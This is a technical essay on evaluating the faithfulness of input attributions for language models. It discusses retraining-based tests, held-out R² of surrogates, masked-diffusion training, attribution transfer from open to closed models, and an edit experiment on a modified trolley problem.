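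Retraining also produces a different model from the one the attribution explains. If someone removed "Posting" from every message and retrained the newsgroup classifier that relied on it, the new classifier would probably rely on "Host" or "Re" instead and be nearly as accurate. ROAR would then give a low score to an attribution that had correctly identified what the original classifier used. ROAR measures whether the removed features held information that the rest of the input lacks, which is useful to know about a dataset, while held-out R² measures what one particular model's output depends on.

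ROAR also needs a new training run for every attribution method and every share of pixels removed, which rules it out for large language models. An alternative that needs less compute is to train the model on random masks once, before anyone computes an attribution, and deploy that same model.

### Training the model on the masks

Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, take this route and build it into their definition of faithfulness. They define it relative to a set of interventions, such as masking tokens, and a tolerance ξ. The first condition, *agreement*, is that the attribution predicts the effect of each intervention before anyone runs it:

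|observed change in the output − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The second condition, *validity*, is that the model was trained on the altered inputs, or explicitly regularised for them.

Held-out R² measures only agreement, and less strictly than the definition requires, because it averages error over masks while the definition limits the error for each intervention. For example, the additive surrogate for the tenth-power function scored 0.96 on random masks but was off by 0.99 on the full input. Validity depends on how the developers trained the model, so no score computed afterwards can establish it. A surrogate for an ordinary language model could have an R² of 1 on placeholder masks and still fail the definition.

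Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs, meets the second condition for masking. It is a *diffusion language model*, which learns to reconstruct text after a random share of the tokens has been masked. This share varies from 0 to 100% between blocks of text, so half-masked text is routine in its training. It also has a module that routes its predictions through a library of over 33,000 named concepts.

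In experiments spanning three orders of magnitude of training compute, Madsen and colleagues found that the concept module reduced performance slightly, and that the reduction didn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. These results suggest that developers can design for interpretability without giving up much capability. They provide little evidence about input attributions, because the four interpretability measures Madsen and colleagues track all concern the concepts.

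For input attributions, they use Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a path from the mask token's embedding to the real word's embedding. They describe the points on this path as states the model was trained on, but that seems true only of the two ends, since the training inputs contain mask tokens and real words but never blends of the two. Held-out R² on random masks would be a natural test of agreement for this model. The usual objection that masked inputs are unfamiliar wouldn't apply, because the model was trained on them.

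Training on masks also changes how a model responds to a missing word. The model can learn to infer some missing words from the rest of the text, so its output for a masked input is closer to an average over the words that could fill the gap. If "never" is hidden in the phrase "never fails" in an enthusiastic review, the model may infer the negation and still rate the review as positive. "Never" would then get a low attribution score, even though deleting it reverses the meaning of the sentence.

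### The model may know the answer without the context

A low attribution can mean that a passage is irrelevant, or that the model has already learned its content. Trinh and colleagues tested whether attribution methods can distinguish these cases. They paired each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity with six passages, three from documents they also used to fine-tune the models and three from documents they kept out of fine-tuning. They then compared how four attribution methods, including ContextCite, ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3 32B.

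They measured agreement between rankings with *rank-biased overlap*. With their setting, half of the weight depends on whether the two rankings have the same passage at the top, a quarter on how much the top two overlap, and so on. Identical rankings score 1, and two random orders of six passages would average about 0.32. The results ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, so the lowest were barely better than chance.

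Some of this reshuffling may not be caused by the new knowledge, because fine-tuning also changes a model in other ways. Fine-tuning a second copy on unrelated documents would show how much of it has other causes. The two groups of passages may also overlap in content, since Trinh and colleagues retrieved both to help answer the same question.

They then converted the attributions into guesses about where each passage came from. For two of the methods, for example, they counted a passage as new to the model if it received more than an equal share of the total attribution. The best result for any method was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. So in this experiment, a low score couldn't be used to tell whether the model had already learned a passage or the passage didn't help.

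An attribution can predict held-out ablations accurately both before and after fine-tuning and still change, because the model has changed. ContextCite's linear datamodeling score reached 0.97 for Llama 3 8B on one set of questions and 0.87 on HotpotQA, but Trinh and colleagues measured these scores on ordinary datasets, not on the cybersecurity questions.

A model's prior knowledge can make a high R² misleading, because R² measures the share of variance explained and doesn't show how large that variance is. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.97 with no context and 0.99 with the full context, and stays between the two for every mask. The log-probability then varies by at most about 0.02, so a surrogate with an R² of 0.95 would explain nearly all of a variation that is too small to matter. To catch this, analysts should report f for the full input and for the empty one alongside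 R², which takes only one extra run with every feature removed. If the two values are almost equal, the attribution explains little about why the model gave its answer, however high the R².

### Equal scores, different explanations

Two surrogates with the same R² can imply different causes. Suppose the interaction between sentences 2 and 5 accounts for 10% of the variance of f, and the interaction between sentences 7 and 9 accounts for another 10%. A surrogate that lacks only one of these interactions has an R² of 0.9, whichever one it lacks. Someone who sees only one such surrogate will get an incomplete list of causes, with no sign that anything is missing.

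Two surrogates that both score 0.9 can have a mean squared difference of up to 40% of the variance of f. Each has a mean squared error of 10% of the variance. If their errors are equal and opposite, the gap between their predictions is twice the error of either, so the squared gap is four times as large. At a score of 0.99, the limit is 4%. An analyst can measure the actual gap by fitting the surrogate twice on separate sets of masks and comparing the predictions, with no further model runs.

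Even a perfect surrogate allows several explanations, because researchers can summarise the same function in different ways. Kang and colleagues give formulas that convert Fourier coefficients into interaction scores. For example, the Banzhaf interaction score of a set S is (−2)^|S| · F(S), where F(S) is the Fourier coefficient of S. The Faith-Banzhaf scores are the Möbius coefficients when the interaction order is not limited.

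Suppose that f is 1 if the model sees all of three particular sentences, and 0 otherwise. Every row of this table comes from that one function:

| Score | Each sentence | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf interaction score | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction score | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

A reader might conclude from the first row that no sentence matters by itself, and from the second that each matters somewhat. Both conclusions are right, because a Möbius coefficient measures what a set of sentences adds to an otherwise empty input, while a Banzhaf score averages a sentence's effect over the presence and absence of the others. R² can't be used to choose between these summaries, because it measures how well a function predicts the model's outputs, and both summaries describe the same function. It also doesn't show how the network combines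 the three sentences internally, for the reason the sorting algorithms illustrated.

### Attributions measured on another model

Many people want to explain a closed model that they can reach only through a company's servers. A common shortcut is to compute the attribution on an open model and assume that it carries over. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. (In their title, "surrogate" means an open model that stands in for a closed one.)

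Their main test used 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each model, they recorded the log-odds of the two answers, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change. They compared pairs of models by the squared correlation of these numbers, which is more lenient than held-out R² because it ignores differences in scale and offset. The table gives the median over pairs of models.

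| Comparison | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, sentences removed | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| All questions, single words removed | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| Only questions where the right answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Only questions where it is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| One right answer at a time, both models correct | about 0.2 | 0.51 to 0.56 |

The last three rows are for removed sentences. Models that agree on the answer often disagree about which words it depended on. Random variation explains little of the disagreement over sentences, since repeated measurements agreed at 0.913 or better. Closely related models agreed much more than the median pair. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, for example, agreed at 0.826 on sentence attributions.

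Two models that are usually right will agree on predictions simply because both separate true statements from false ones. When Chlenski and colleagues compared only statements with the same right answer (the lower rows), most of the gap between agreement on predictions and agreement on attributions disappeared, and it reversed when both models were correct. The gap in the first row therefore shouldn't be read as a fixed property of language models. The low agreement on single words is more worrying for anyone who wants to use an open model's scores to highlight the important words in a closed model's prompt.

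Models with similar internals don't necessarily have similar attributions. Attention to each sentence was very similar across different open models (median agreement 0.904), but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another model's attributions (median 0.002).

A stand-in can still work well on some prompts. On the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen 2.5 14B's answer, Qwen was right 82% of the time about which passage sentence most influenced GPT-4o. Chance would give 29%, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question gave 63%. On the other two-thirds, Qwen was right only 47% of the time.

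Anyone with access to a closed model's log-probabilities can test the transfer directly by fitting the surrogate on the open model, running a few hundred random masks on the closed one, and computing R² against the closed model's outputs, with and without refitting the scale and constant. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they don't expose log-probabilities. Testing those models would require sampling answers repeatedly and allowing for the noise ceiling.

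### The trade between score and length

A surrogate can predict well and still be hard to read. Butler and colleagues want ProxySPEX's surrogates to be succinct as well as faithful. On film reviews of 256 to 512 words, ProxySPEX needs roughly 200 coefficients, which is fewer than a marginal attribution's one number per word. But a marginal attribution can be shown as colours on the text and read at a glance, while 200 overlapping sets of words are much harder to display. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that going through interactions by hand can be slow, and that how to draw them usefully depends on the kind of input.

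By Parseval's identity, a term with an accurate coefficient raises R² by its share of the variance, so the best surrogate with k terms keeps the k largest coefficients. Suppose f has 1,000 non-zero coefficients besides its mean, and each one's share of the variance is proportional to 1/rank, so the second-largest has half the share of the largest, the third-largest has a third, and so on.

| Terms kept | R² |
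|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

Going from 10 terms to 200 doubles the score but makes the explanation twenty times as long. If the terms' contributions declined more steeply, ten might be enough, so analysts should plot the score against the number of terms for each input they explain. The right length also depends on the purpose. A program that uses the surrogate to choose which passages to drop from a prompt can use all 200 terms, while a person deciding whether to trust an answer may read only five.

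Showing the person those five terms next to the full surrogate's score would be misleading. In the example, the figure would show a score of 0.79, although the five terms alone score only 0.31. Recomputing R² for only the displayed terms fixes this, and it takes no new model runs if the test outputs are still available.

A function can also be simpler than its number of Fourier coefficients suggests. If a model needs five particular sentences to all be present, one presence term, which is nonzero only when all five are there, can replace 32 Fourier coefficients. Some of ProxySPEX's 200 coefficients may combine in the same way, so it is worth trying both Fourier and presence terms and showing the shorter version.

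### The trolley problem, an edit outside the masks

An explanation is most useful if someone can act on it, and acting on it also tests it. The best example so far is the modified trolley problem that GPT-4o mini usually got wrong. The trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever may strain the reader's muscles. The model has to say whether "You should not pull the lever" is true.

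Kang and colleagues computed the SHAP and SPEX attributions by replacing words with a placeholder, but Butler and colleagues tested them by replacing words with synonyms. Replacing "trolley", SHAP's top word, had little effect, while replacing all four words in the negative interaction SPEX found nearly eliminated the failures.

This result is stronger evidence than a high R² would be, because the edited prompt is normal English. A strange reaction to placeholders, which could raise R², couldn't make the model answer a fluent question correctly. Synonyms weren't used to fit either attribution, so the success didn't depend on the test resembling the training masks. The test measured the share of correct answers, which is what a user of the model cares about. The two attributions also led to different edits, only one of which worked, whereas it is seldom clear what to change from a difference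 of 0.1 in R².

However, the comparison wasn't quite even, because SPEX's edit changed more words than SHAP's, which made the prompt more likely to stop resembling the famous puzzle. A fairer test would also replace SHAP's four most negative words and, in separate prompts, four random content words. Butler and colleagues also don't give exact failure rates for the edited prompts.

The interaction also doesn't fully explain the result. Taken alone, a negative interaction among four words is an effect that appears only when all four are present, so it should disappear without "trolley", but replacing that word did little. Perhaps "tram" is close enough in meaning that the model still treats the prompt as the classic problem, in which case a synonym doesn't have the same effect as a placeholder. Or perhaps any one of the words is enough to trigger the wrong answer, and SPEX's lower-order terms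 reflect this. SPEX identified useful words to change, but its surrogate didn't clearly predict what each change would do.

Kang and colleagues also ran the same prompt 1,000 times on Llama 3.2 3B, which was right 11.8% of the time, close to GPT-4o mini's 8%. But the explanations differed between the two models. For Llama, SHAP attributed the errors to words such as "pulling" and "lever", and SPEX found an interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet" in the final sentence, which is about physical strain. Deleting that sentence raised the accuracy to only 20.8%. Two models can thus fail the same question at almost the same rate for different reasons, and an explanation of one model's errors may be a poor guide to fixing the other's.

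One prompt isn't enough to tell which method is better. A convincing test would use perhaps 30 prompts, chosen by someone other than SPEX's developers. For each prompt, the tester would write down the edit chosen using each method's attribution before running either edit, change the same number of words in both, and run each edited prompt about 100 times. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would win on 21 or more of the 30 prompts only about 4% of the time.
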